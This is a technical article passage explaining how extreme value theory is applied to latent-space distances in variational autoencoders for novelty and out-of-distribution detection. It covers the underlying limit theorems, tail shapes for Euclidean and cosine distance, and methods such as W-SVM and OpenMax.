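# Extreme value theory on latent-space distances for novelty detection in deep generative models

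## What is novelty detection in a deep generative model, and why measure latent distances?

Novelty detection means deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that a model learned in training. Deep generative models seem well suited to this because they are neural networks that learn the distribution of their data well enough to produce new examples. One of them, the variational autoencoder, encodes each input as a short vector of numbers, which is a point in a latent space. Some methods measure the distance from an input's point to the points of known data. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to decide which distances are large enough to mark an input as novel.

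Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition*, tried this on a model trained only on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of garments in ten classes. The model classified 90.92% of held-out garment images correctly. They then gave it handwritten digits from MNIST. The model has no class for digits, and an ordinary classifier still assigns each digit to a garment class, often with high confidence.

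They compared several criteria for flagging the digits, setting each cut-off so that 95% of held-out clothing passed. A criterion based on the likelihood of the image under the model flagged 0.601% of the digits, less than the 5% of held-out clothing it flagged by design. The entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads its prediction over many garments, flagged 66.91%. Distance in the latent space, converted to a probability with an extreme value fit, flagged 96.23%. The likelihood criterion worked much better on the colour photographs in CIFAR10, flagging 99.67% of them with the same model.

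### Novelty detection and its neighbours

Several related tasks have similar names. In open-set recognition, a classifier must name the class of inputs from known classes and reject inputs from classes absent in training. Novelty detection requires only a yes-or-no decision about whether an input is novel, even when the training data carry class labels. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues first formally defined open-set recognition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) distinguish it from the older task of classification with a reject option, where the classifier declines low-confidence inputs but every input still belongs to a known class.

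Out-of-distribution detection is a newer term, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates to 2017. Taken literally, it covers any departure from the training distribution, including covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes (sketches of shoes instead of photographs), and semantic shift, where new classes appear. Most work under this name targets semantic shift and expects the classifier to stay accurate on known classes, so for classification the problem is nearly the same as open-set recognition.

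Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differ more in how they are tested than in how they are defined. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset, for example by treating six digits as known classes and the other four as unknown. In out-of-distribution detection, they treat one whole dataset as known and other datasets as unknown. The clothing experiment uses the second setup, although Mundt and colleagues call it open-set recognition. A digit differs from a garment in both class and drawing style, so a detector that flags the digit may be responding to either difference.

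Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a test is, computed from the number of classes. Geng and colleagues found that the formula could give negative values and replaced it with 1 − √(2K / (K + T)), where K is the number of training classes and T the number of test classes. Openness is 13% for the six-four split of the digits and 18% for training on ten garment classes and adding ten digit classes at test time. The measure doesn't account for how similar the classes look, so the six-four split may well be the harder test despite its lower score.

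### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the learning method behind the variational autoencoder. Under this model, each input x is generated in two steps. First, a latent vector z is drawn from a fixed prior distribution p(z), usually a standard normal with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate. Then a neural network called the decoder maps z to a distribution p(x|z) over possible inputs, from which x is drawn.

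Training should make the observed data probable. But the probability of an input x is the integral of p(x|z)p(z) over all z, which cannot be computed in practice for a deep network. The posterior p(z|x), the distribution of latent vectors that could have produced x, is intractable for the same reason. A second network, the encoder, therefore supplies an approximate posterior q(z|x). It maps x to a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent coordinate, which define a Gaussian centered on μ. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) explains that one encoder serves all inputs, so encoding a new input takes a single pass through the network. The encoder also returns a code for any input of the right size, whether a garment or a digit.

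The training objective follows from an identity:

log p(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Here E is an average over z drawn from q(z|x), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The last term contains the unknown true posterior, but because that term cannot be negative, the first two terms together never exceed log p(x). They form the evidence lower bound, which training maximises. The bound is exact only when the approximate posterior equals the true one (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

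The first term rewards reconstruction. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian with fixed variance, the term equals a negative multiple of the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, plus a constant. The second term is a penalty, and for Gaussian clouds it has a closed form:

KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The penalty pulls every mean towards zero and every standard deviation towards one. The algorithm computes each sample as z = μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. This keeps the randomness separate from μ and σ, which the network has to learn, so the encoder can be trained by gradient descent.

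A later variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a weight β. A large β pulls the clouds together around the origin, and a small β lets them move apart and become narrower. If β is at least one, the objective is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood. If β is below one, it may not be, but the model can still be trained on it.

Mundt and colleagues add a classifier p(y|z) that predicts the class label y from the latent vector. Their joint model is p(x,y,z) = p(x|z) p(y|z) p(z), and training maximises

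E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The classifier is a single linear layer, so it can separate only classes that flat boundaries can divide. The encoder therefore has to gather the codes of each class into a region of their own, which makes the mean code of a class a sensible point to measure from. The decoder forces the codes to retain information about the whole image, whereas a classifier alone could discard everything that does not help to tell the known classes apart. In an earlier workshop study, *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019) resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels in three channels, or 3,072 numbers, and encoded them in 60 latent dimensions.

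### Where the encoded data lie

Each training input contributes its own cloud q(z|x). The average of the clouds over all N training inputs is the aggregate posterior:

q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z|xₙ)

The prior p(z) is an assumption made before training, and the aggregate posterior q(z) describes where the encoder has put the data. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (Bauer and Mnih, 2018) uses the fact that the penalty, averaged over the training set, exactly equals KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) plus the mutual information between inputs and codes, which is how much a code reveals about its input. Training therefore pushes the aggregate posterior towards the prior, but a mismatch usually remains in trained models.

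In the classifying model, the mismatch arises partly because the classifier scores better when the classes lie well apart, whereas a standard normal distribution is continuous. Mundt and colleagues name linear class separation and the β term as two influences that widen the mismatch. They also consider some mismatch desirable, even without labels. The latent distributions of different inputs need to overlap enough that the latent space doesn't become a lookup table, but not so completely that they carry no information about the inputs.

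Suppose the one-dimensional latent codes of two equally common classes lie around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their mixture, the aggregate posterior, has mean zero and variance 1.04, nearly the same as the standard normal prior. But at z = 0, where the prior density peaks at about 0.4, the density of the aggregate posterior is about 0.000007, so almost no training data lie there. A detector that scored codes by their prior density would accept an input encoded at that point, while one that measured distance would place it five standard deviations from either class mean.

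Regions with high density under the prior and low density under the aggregate posterior are called holes. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2023), in *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder*, describe pockets, holes and clusters as a known failing of the standard model. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) shows a variational autoencoder, trained only on the digits 0 and 1 with a latent space shaped like the surface of a sphere, that maps images of the unknown digit 9 densely into the hole. This is one small model with very little room in its latent space, so it does not establish that unknown inputs generally land in holes.

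Not every model has holes, either. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports none in plain variational autoencoders for text. Holes appeared once researchers applied remedies for posterior collapse, a failure in which the codes lose their information about the inputs. If the encoder gives every input the same distribution of codes as the prior, the aggregate posterior matches the prior perfectly, but latent distances carry no information about novelty. A good match between the two distributions therefore doesn't show that a latent space suits novelty detection.

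The direct remedy would be to score an input by the density of the aggregate posterior at its code. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes this calculation as usually prohibitive because it runs over the whole training set. The aggregate posterior could also replace the prior during training, but Bauer and Mnih point out that such a prior essentially memorises the training set and tends to overfit.

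Mundt and colleagues use latent distance instead of density. They compute the mean code of each known class from correctly classified training inputs, then measure the distance from an input's code to such a mean. They fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances in each class to estimate how far the class's codes extend from the mean. The method stores only one mean vector and a few parameters per class, but this summarizes the aggregate posterior coarsely. If a class's codes formed two separate clumps, the mean would fall between them, where there are few or no codes.

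### Open space risk

The case for a boundary of some kind does not depend on generative models. Scheirer and colleagues observed that a linear classifier assigns a label to points arbitrarily far from any training example, where it has no basis for one. They call the region far from known data open space and define the open space risk of a recogniser f, which outputs 1 where it recognises a known class and 0 elsewhere, as

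R(f) = ∫ₒ f(x) dx / ∫ₛ f(x) dx

O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. The ratio is the share of the recogniser's positive response, by volume, that falls far from training data. The user chooses what distance counts as far. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) recounts a later definition, in which open space is everything outside the balls of a chosen radius around the training examples. For several known classes, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) takes the union of the open regions that carry any known label.

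Minimising open space risk alone would produce a recogniser that accepts only inputs very close to its training examples and rejects almost every new garment. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of open space risk and the error on training data, with a constant that sets their relative weight.

The classifier inside the joint model gives every class a region of latent space that extends to infinity. With ten classes in 60 dimensions, each region is bounded by at most nine flat surfaces, which are too few to enclose it. A limit on latent distance cuts these regions down, and in high dimensions its exact position greatly affects the open-space risk. If the known codes of a class fill a ball and the recogniser accepts a ball with a radius 10% larger, then in 60 dimensions 99.7% of the accepted volume is open space. Volume is a poor guide to how often unknown inputs fall there,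 however, and Scheirer and colleagues present their formula for the risk as only one possible definition. The choice of distance also matters. Mundt and colleagues use cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores length, so their limit leaves a cone that still extends to infinity.

### Scores, cut-offs and measures

The simplest detector classifies an input x as unknown when its score s(x), which is larger for inputs that seem more novel, exceeds a cut-off t. Latent distance and the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x), can each serve as the score without any fitted distribution.

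The false-rejection rate is the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly classifies as unknown. Known data alone are enough to control it. In the clothing experiment, Mundt and colleagues held out 5% of the data for validation and set each cut-off so that 95% of the validation scores counted as known. The latent criterion then rejected 5.216% of fresh clothing images, close to the intended 5%. The share of unknown inputs detected cannot be controlled this way because it depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Yang and colleagues describe a common measure of the same trade-off, the share of unknown inputs accepted when 95% of known inputs are accepted. For the digits, this share was just under 4%.

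A detector's usefulness depends on how common unknown inputs are, even though these rates do not. If one input in a thousand were a digit, the latent criterion at these rates would reject more than fifty garments for every digit it caught.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of cut-off. It equals the probability that a random unknown input receives a higher score than a random known one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing a distance with its square, or with any other strictly increasing function, does not change it. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC but a badly placed cut-off, which can be detected only from the rates at that cut-off.

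## What does extreme value theory say about the largest distances?

A few thousand validation distances are enough to set the cut-off for a detector that may reject one known input in twenty, because plenty of them fall near the right value. But a detector that may reject only one known input in 100,000 needs a cut-off beyond nearly all the measured distances, which has to be extrapolated. Extreme value theory provides a formula for this. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare it to the central limit theorem. Just as averages of many kinds of data approach a normal distribution, the upper tails of many kinds of data approach a single family of curves.

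Like any cut-off set from known data alone, an extrapolated one controls only the false-rejection rate, not the share of unknown inputs detected.

### The maximum of a sample

Suppose the latent distances X₁, …, Xₙ of n known inputs are independent and share one distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that a distance is at most x. The largest distance, Mₙ, is at most x exactly when all n distances are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. As n grows, this probability falls to zero at every x where F(x) < 1. Extreme value theory obtains an informative limit by subtracting a number bₙ from the maximum and dividing by a positive number aₙ, both of which may change with n.

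The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which dates from 1928 and 1943, restricts the possible results. If there are constants for which

P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ z) → G(z) as n → ∞

and the limit G is non-degenerate, then G is a generalized extreme value distribution:

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

This holds for all z at which the square bracket is positive. The location μ and the scale σ > 0 shift and stretch the curve, and the shape parameter ξ determines its type. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]}. *Weak Convergence (IIA)* (2018) defines a degenerate distribution as one that puts all its probability on a single point. If degenerate limits were allowed, one could divide any maximum by an enormous aₙ and get a limit of zero, whatever the distribution of the data.

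The limit is easy to calculate for some simple distributions:

- If F(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the exponential distribution, then P(Mₙ − log n ≤ z) = (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)). This is the Gumbel distribution, with ξ = 0.
- If distances are uniform between 0 and 1, then P(n(Mₙ − 1) ≤ z) = (1 + z/n)ⁿ for negative z, which tends to e^z. This is a reversed Weibull distribution with ξ = −1.
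- If the probability of exceeding x is 1/x for x above 1, then P(Mₙ/n ≤ z) = (1 − 1/(nz))ⁿ, which tends to e^(−1/z). This is a Fréchet distribution with ξ = 1.

The domain of attraction of a limit is the set of distributions F whose rescaled maxima converge to it. Membership depends only on the upper tail of F. *Extremes and regular variation* (Bingham and Ostaszewski, 2020) lists the exact criteria. F lies in the Fréchet domain when its tail 1 − F(x) falls like a power of x, apart from slowly varying factors. F lies in the reversed Weibull domain when it has a finite upper endpoint and its tail falls like a power of the gap between x and that endpoint. The uniform distribution is one example. The Gumbel domain contains the distributions whose tails, once rescaled, are approximately exponential far enough out.

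The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. Most well-known distributions belong to a domain of attraction, but a distribution whose tail falls as slowly as 1/log x, which is slower than any power, does not.

The theorem also assumes independence, but some results hold without it. *Extreme-Value Analysis of Standardized Gaussian Increments* (2007) restates the known result that a stationary sequence of correlated normal variables keeps the Gumbel limit, with the same constants, if the correlation between variables n steps apart falls faster than 1/log n. Latent distances have no such order. They share an encoder and a class mean computed from the same codes, so independence is at best an approximation.

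### Excesses over a threshold

Hydrologists often keep the highest water level of each year, which gives one maximum per block of data. The latent distances of a class have no natural blocks, and keeping only the maxima of arbitrary blocks would discard many large values. The alternative is to choose a high threshold u and keep the excess X − u of every distance X above it.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, covers this case. Suppose F lies in the domain of attraction of an extreme value distribution with shape ξ. Then there is a positive scale σ(u) such that, as u approaches the upper endpoint of F,

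P(X − u > yσ(u) | X > u) → (1 + ξy)₊^(−1/ξ) for y > 0

The plus sign means that negative values in the bracket become zero, and for ξ = 0 the limit is e^(−y). Conversely, excesses have a limit of this form only if the rescaled maxima converge, and ξ is the same in both theorems.

A short argument shows why. For large n, the maximum has distribution F(x)ⁿ ≈ G(x), once μ and σ have absorbed the constants aₙ and bₙ. Taking logarithms, and using log F(x) ≈ −(1 − F(x)) where F is close to one, gives

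1 − F(x) ≈ (1/n)[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The probability that a distance exceeds u by more than y, given that it exceeds u, is the tail probability at u + y divided by the tail probability at u. The factor 1/n cancels, leaving [1 + ξy/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ), where σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ).

Above a fixed high threshold, the excess y therefore follows approximately the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σᵤ)₊^(−1/ξ), or 1 − e^(−y/σᵤ) if ξ = 0

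The largest 5% of the distances in a class are excesses of this kind, so the GPD is their limit law.

*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) describes the property that makes the GPD useful for extrapolation. If the excesses over u follow a GPD exactly, so do the excesses over any higher threshold v that the data can reach, with the same shape ξ and a scale of σᵤ + ξ(v − u). A curve fitted to moderately large distances then also describes much larger ones. To check the fit, one can plot the mean excess against the threshold. If ξ is below one, the mean excess over v is (σᵤ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ), so the plot should be a straight line that is level when ξ is zero and falls when ξ is negative.

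### Three types of tail

The sign of ξ determines whether the fitted curve has an upper limit for the known distances. For a GPD with a scale of one, the probability of an excess larger than 5 is e^(−5), or 0.7%, when ξ = 0 and 8.2% when ξ = 0.5. It is zero when ξ = −0.25, because the distribution ends at −σ/ξ = 4.

| Shape ξ | Limit for maxima | Upper endpoint of the data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
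| Negative | Reversed Weibull | Finite | Uniform, beta |
| Zero | Gumbel | Finite or infinite | Exponential, normal |
| Positive | Fréchet | Infinite | Pareto, Cauchy |

If the distances of known inputs had a negative ξ, they would have an upper endpoint, a distance that no known input could exceed. A cut-off at that endpoint would have a false-rejection rate of zero. If the known distances have no upper endpoint, every cut-off rejects some known inputs, and the choice of cut-off only determines how many.

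The value ξ = 0 does not determine whether the endpoint is finite. *Characterization of valid auxiliary functions for representations of extreme value distributions* (2023) notes that the Gumbel domain includes distributions with finite endpoints as well as infinite ones. For example, a distribution whose tail is proportional to exp(−c/(1 − x)) as x approaches 1 has a finite endpoint at 1, but its tail vanishes so quickly there that excesses look exponential at every scale.

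### Euclidean distance to a class mean

Suppose the codes of a known class follow a normal distribution around the class mean, with variance one in each of d latent dimensions and no correlation between them. The squared Euclidean distance from a code to the mean is then the sum of d squared standard normal variables. Its square root, the distance itself, follows a chi distribution with density

f(x) = x^(d−1) e^(−x²/2) / [2^(d/2−1) Γ(d/2)]

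where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The factor x^(d−1) comes from the surface area of a sphere of radius x, which grows with x, and e^(−x²/2) comes from the density of codes at that radius, which falls.

In 60 dimensions, the number Mundt and colleagues used in their 2019 workshop study, the mean distance is about 7.71 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the class occupies a thin shell around its mean. Of the known codes, 5% lie beyond 8.89 and 0.1% lie beyond 9.98. Raising the cut-off by about 12%, from 8.89 to 9.98, therefore reduces the number of known inputs rejected by a factor of fifty.

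For large u, as Hashorva (2008), in *Asymptotics of the Norm of Elliptical Random Vectors*, recalls, the tail of this distribution behaves like

1 − F(u) ≈ u^(d−2) e^(−u²/2) / [2^(d/2−1) Γ(d/2)]

To find the tail type, compare the tail at u + y/u with the tail at u. The constant cancels, and the ratio is approximately

(1 + y/u²)^(d−2) · exp(−y − y²/(2u²))

As u grows, every term with u² in a denominator goes to zero, which leaves e^(−y). The excesses are therefore exponential in the limit, with scale 1/u and ξ = 0. The chi distribution has no upper endpoint, so a known input could in principle lie at any distance.

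A normally distributed class still lies in the Gumbel domain when its variances are unequal, even though the distances are much larger in some directions than in others. Hashorva's result for a normal distribution with any covariance matrix shows that the largest variance determines the exponential part of the tail, while the smaller variances affect only the factors that multiply it.

### Cosine distance to a class mean

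Cosine distance is D = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle at the origin between a code and the class mean. It ranges from 0, when they point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. Because D cannot exceed 2, ξ cannot be positive.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2) for the angle θ between two uniformly random directions in d dimensions. The same density applies when one direction is fixed, such as the direction of a class mean. Near θ = π, sin θ is approximately π − θ, so the probability that θ is within a small angle ε of π is proportional to ε^(d−1).

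It remains to convert the angle into a distance. Close to the opposite direction, D ≈ 2 − (π − θ)²/2. For D to lie within s of its maximum, π − θ must be smaller than √(2s), and the probability of this is proportional to s^((d−1)/2). The tail thus falls like a power of the gap to a finite endpoint, which is the criterion for the reversed Weibull domain. The exponent equals −1/ξ, so

ξ = −2/(d − 1)

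In 60 dimensions this is about −0.034.

This also holds when directions aren't uniform, as long as their density is continuous and positive around the direction opposite the class mean. A normal distribution of codes around any centre meets this condition. A class whose codes filled a cone with a sharp edge, with none outside it, would not. The endpoint would then be the edge of the cone, and ξ would be −1.

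The shape parameter ξ also depends on how distance is expressed. The angle θ ranks inputs in the same order as cosine distance, so both give the same AUROC. But the exponent for the angle is d − 1, which gives ξ = −1/(d − 1), half the value for cosine distance. A nonlinear transformation of a distance can change ξ, although a change of unit does not.

### What the tail looks like at a usable threshold

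These values of ξ are limits for a threshold that approaches the upper endpoint. Actual thresholds lie much lower, and the difference matters here. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, describe a correction due to Richard Smith. It uses the reciprocal hazard function

r(u) = (1 − F(u))/f(u)

which is the probability of exceeding u divided by the density at u. A GPD with scale r(u) and shape r′(u), the derivative of r, approximates the excesses over u better than one with the limiting shape. For the chi distribution the derivative works out as

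r′(u) = r(u)[u − (d − 1)/u] − 1

In 60 dimensions, with the threshold at the 95% point of 8.89, r(u) is about 0.359 and the bracket about 2.26. The shape is therefore −0.19, although its limit is zero. The same calculation for cosine distance, with uniform directions, gives similar values:

| Distance to the class mean, d = 60 | ξ in the limit | Shape at the 95% point | Shape at the 99.9% point |
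|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, unit normal codes | 0 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Cosine, uniform directions | −0.034 | −0.22 | −0.11 |

At any practical threshold, the shape parameters for both distances are clearly negative and similar. The theoretical difference in shape between a tail with an endpoint and one without is smaller than the error from using a threshold below the limit.

The maximum of normal data has the Gumbel distribution as its limit. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) recounts that Fisher and Tippett found in 1928 that a negative shape fits better at every finite sample size. The approximation error shrinks at the rate 1/log n with the limiting shape and 1/(log n)² with the corrected one. In *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013) prove that, with well-chosen norming constants, the distribution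 function of the normalized maximum differs from the Gumbel distribution function by at most 1/log n. For 6,000 values, the number of training images per class in FashionMNIST, this bound is 0.115, and halving it would take 36 million values.

A fitted curve follows the data at the threshold, so maximum likelihood shape estimates, which make the observed excesses most probable, tend to be nearer to r′(u) than to the limit. For Euclidean distance, a GPD with the corrected scale and shape at the 95% point ends at 8.89 + 0.359/0.19, or about 10.8, even though the true distribution has no endpoint. About one known code in 50,000 lies beyond 10.8, and the fitted curve would give each of them a probability of zero. For cosine distance, the same construction gives an endpoint near 1.49 instead of the true 2. The fit may still be good over the range of the data, but Belzile and Davison warn that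 extrapolation far beyond that range is bound to be biased.

The endpoint of 2 has little practical meaning in 60 dimensions. Among 6,000 uniformly random directions, the largest cosine distance to a fixed direction would typically be around 1.44, and a distance above 1.9 would occur less than once in 10²² codes. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations of 50 random directions. Their limit law for a fixed number of dimensions fitted the smallest angle well in two dimensions but badly in 30, where the smallest angle did not come close to zero. They derived a separate limit for when the dimension grows with the number of directions n, fast enough that log n divided by the dimension tends to zero. All the angles then concentrate around 90 degrees, and the extreme ones, after a logarithmic transformation, follow a Gumbel-type law.

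Sampling error makes the limiting shapes even harder to tell apart. Belzile and Davison's 2026 review gives a large-sample variance for the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ that corresponds to a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. The largest 5% of 6,000 distances provide 300 excesses, so the standard error is about 0.06, almost twice the difference between −0.034 and 0. Making that difference equal to two standard errors would take more than 3,000 excesses, which is over half of the class, and most of those distances would not be extreme.

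### The ordinary and the reversed Weibull distribution

Two different distributions share the name Weibull, and confusing them changes the assumption about the tail. The ordinary Weibull distribution has the distribution function

F(x) = 1 − exp[−(x/λ)^κ] for x ≥ 0

with a scale λ and a shape κ. It starts at zero and has no upper limit. The reversed Weibull distribution is its mirror image, shifted so that it ends at b:

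W(x) = exp[−((b − x)/σ)^α] for x < b, and 1 for x ≥ b

It has no lower limit. Its exponent is α = −1/ξ, so a large α corresponds to a ξ just below zero.

The reversed Weibull is the limit for maxima of data with a finite upper endpoint, provided the tail meets the power condition. The ordinary Weibull is the corresponding limit for minima, because the smallest of several numbers is minus the largest of their negatives. For the angles studied by Cai and colleagues in a fixed number of dimensions, the smallest angle and the gap between the largest angle and π, suitably scaled, both have an ordinary Weibull limit with κ = d − 1, so the largest angle has a reversed Weibull limit.

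The ordinary Weibull is the right limit for the distance from a new input to the nearest training point. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, consider the distance from the input to a random training point in p dimensions. If the training density at the input is continuous and positive, the probability that this distance is below a small δ is the density times the volume of a ball of radius δ. This probability is proportional to δ^p, so the distance to the nearest training point, multiplied by n^(1/p), has an ordinary Weibull limit with κ = p. For negated distances, the shape parameter is ξ = −1/p.

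The largest distances to a class mean are maxima, so this argument doesn't cover them. The ordinary Weibull can be fitted to them for convenience, but that means assuming ξ = 0 and no upper endpoint. Hashorva shows that any tail of the form x^N exp(−δx^τ), with positive δ and τ, lies in the Gumbel domain. The ordinary Weibull is the case N = 0, so its tail is of Gumbel type for every value of the shape κ.

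An ordinary Weibull curve may still fit the distances well. In two latent dimensions, the Euclidean distance from a unit normal code to its mean follows an ordinary Weibull distribution exactly, with κ = 2. In more dimensions, the Weibull is only an approximation. If κ is above one, it has a negative r′(u) at every finite threshold, much as the chi distribution does at the thresholds in the table. Neither limit theorem gives the ordinary Weibull as the distribution of large distances, so whether a published Weibull fit is adequate depends on the data and the fitting procedure.

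### From a fitted tail to a cut-off

Suppose a share η of known distances lies above the threshold u, and the excesses follow a GPD with scale σ and shape ξ. The probability that a known distance exceeds some larger value q is the probability of exceeding u times the probability of going on to exceed q:

P(X > q) = η[1 + ξ(q − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Setting this equal to a target p and solving for q gives the tail quantile formula:

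q = u + (σ/ξ)[(η/p)^ξ − 1]

Here q is the cut-off and p is its target false-rejection rate. The fitted tail begins at the threshold u and contains a share η of the known distances; p must be smaller than η. The scale σ is specific to the threshold u and has the same unit as the distances. The shape ξ controls how quickly q increases as p decreases. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes q = u + σ log(η/p), so each halving of p raises the cut-off by the same amount, σ log 2. For negative ξ these steps shrink and q approaches the endpoint u − σ/ξ, while for positive ξ the steps grow.

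The factor η is needed because the GPD describes only the distances that exceed u. If the GPD was fitted to the largest 5% of known distances, a point where its distribution function equals 0.95 has a false-rejection rate of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, not 5%.

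## How has extreme value theory been used to reject unknown inputs?

Extreme value theory describes single numbers, so a detector must first reduce an image or latent code to a single number. Researchers have fitted extreme value distributions to the probability density at an input, classifier scores, several kinds of distance, and reconstruction errors. When a detector uses one fitted distribution for all inputs, that distribution only sets the cut-off for rejecting them. Detectors that fit a separate distribution for every class or training point also change how inputs rank by novelty.

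### Densities under a Gaussian mixture

*Extreme value statistics for novelty detection in biomedical signal processing* (Roberts, 2000) proposed deriving a novelty detector's cut-off from extreme value statistics instead of choosing it by rule of thumb, as users often did. A cut-off of three standard deviations above the mean suits a single measurement, because a normal variable exceeds it with a probability of only 0.135%. But among 1,000 independent measurements, the probability that at least one exceeds it is 74%. To limit false alarms to 1% of such batches, the cut-off must be about 4.3 standard deviations, a value derived from the distribution of the maximum.

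Known data may also form several clusters. As Vignotto and Engelke recount, Roberts fitted a Gaussian mixture to the training data in 1999 and used extreme value theory to decide whether a new point was known. Clifton and colleagues (2011) applied the theory to the densities that such a mixture assigns to the data. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of normal distributions,

f(x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

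where component k has weight wₖ, mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ. The negative logarithm −log f(x) is a single number that is large wherever known data are rare. For one component with unit variances and no correlation, it equals r²/2 plus a constant, where r is the Euclidean distance to the mean, so it ranks inputs exactly as that distance does. Its excesses over a high threshold approach an exponential distribution with a scale of one in any number of dimensions. With several components, the score is also high in a gap between two clusters, where the distance to their common mean would be small.

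The accuracy of the cut-off depends on how well the mixture fits the data. In 60 dimensions, a component with a full covariance matrix has 1,890 means, variances and covariances to estimate. The later detectors avoid this estimation by using scores or distances instead of specifying the full density of the data.

### Classifier scores near a class boundary

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A linear SVM's score grows with distance from this boundary, so its confidence can be highest in open space, far from known data. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) introduced the compact abating probability model, in which the probability of class membership instead falls as a point moves from known data towards open space.

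One function with this property is

p(x) = exp[−(d/λ)^κ]

where d is the distance from x to the nearest training point of the class. A recogniser that accepts x only when p(x) ≥ δ accepts distances up to λ(−log δ)^(1/κ). This radius is finite for any δ between 0 and 1, so the accepted region stays near the training data. The guarantee comes from the decline towards zero, not from extreme value theory, and many other decreasing functions would provide it.

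The paper's own classifier, the Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM), uses extreme value theory to convert scores into probabilities. The laboratory's page at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs lists three parts: a one-class model, a probability of inclusion and a probability of exclusion. A one-class model learns from examples of a single class, so it can reject inputs far from all of them. The two probabilities depend on how an input's score compares with the scores of known data near the boundary.

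The survey *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) reports that researchers usually fit a Weibull distribution to match scores, which inputs receive for their own class, and a reversed Weibull to non-match scores, which inputs receive for other classes. The ambiguous scores are the lowest match scores and the highest non-match scores, so researchers use the limiting distributions for minima and maxima respectively. These choices assume that match scores have a finite lower bound and non-match scores have a finite upper bound.

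Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) developed the PI-SVM, a simpler relative of the W-SVM that uses only the probability of inclusion. According to the UCCS page, the W-SVM is generally more accurate but requires more computation.

### OpenMax and the distance to a class mean

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied extreme value theory to a deep network that others had already trained. An image classifier normally ends in the softmax function, which turns the scores v₁, …, v_N for N classes into probabilities that add up to one, leaving no probability for an unknown class. Bendale and Boult replaced softmax with OpenMax, which adds an unknown class without retraining the network.

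The preparation uses only training images that the network classifies correctly:

1. Record each image's activation vector, the list of its scores for all N classes before the softmax.
2. Average the vectors of each class j to obtain its mean activation vector μⱼ.
3. Measure the distance from every vector in the class to μⱼ and fit a Weibull distribution to the η largest distances. The fit gives a shift τⱼ, a scale λⱼ and a shape κⱼ.

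For a new input, the algorithm takes the α classes with the highest scores and measures the distance dⱼ from the input's activation vector to each of their means. The fitted curve converts this into an outlier probability,

ωⱼ = 1 − exp{−[(dⱼ − τⱼ)/λⱼ]^κⱼ}

which is zero for distances below the shift. OpenMax then reduces the score of the class in rank i to

v̂ⱼ = vⱼ[1 − ((α − i)/α) ωⱼ]

OpenMax sums the amounts removed to get the score v̂₀ of the unknown class, then applies a softmax to all N + 1 scores to get the final probabilities. It rejects the input if the unknown class is the most probable or if the highest probability is below a cut-off ε.

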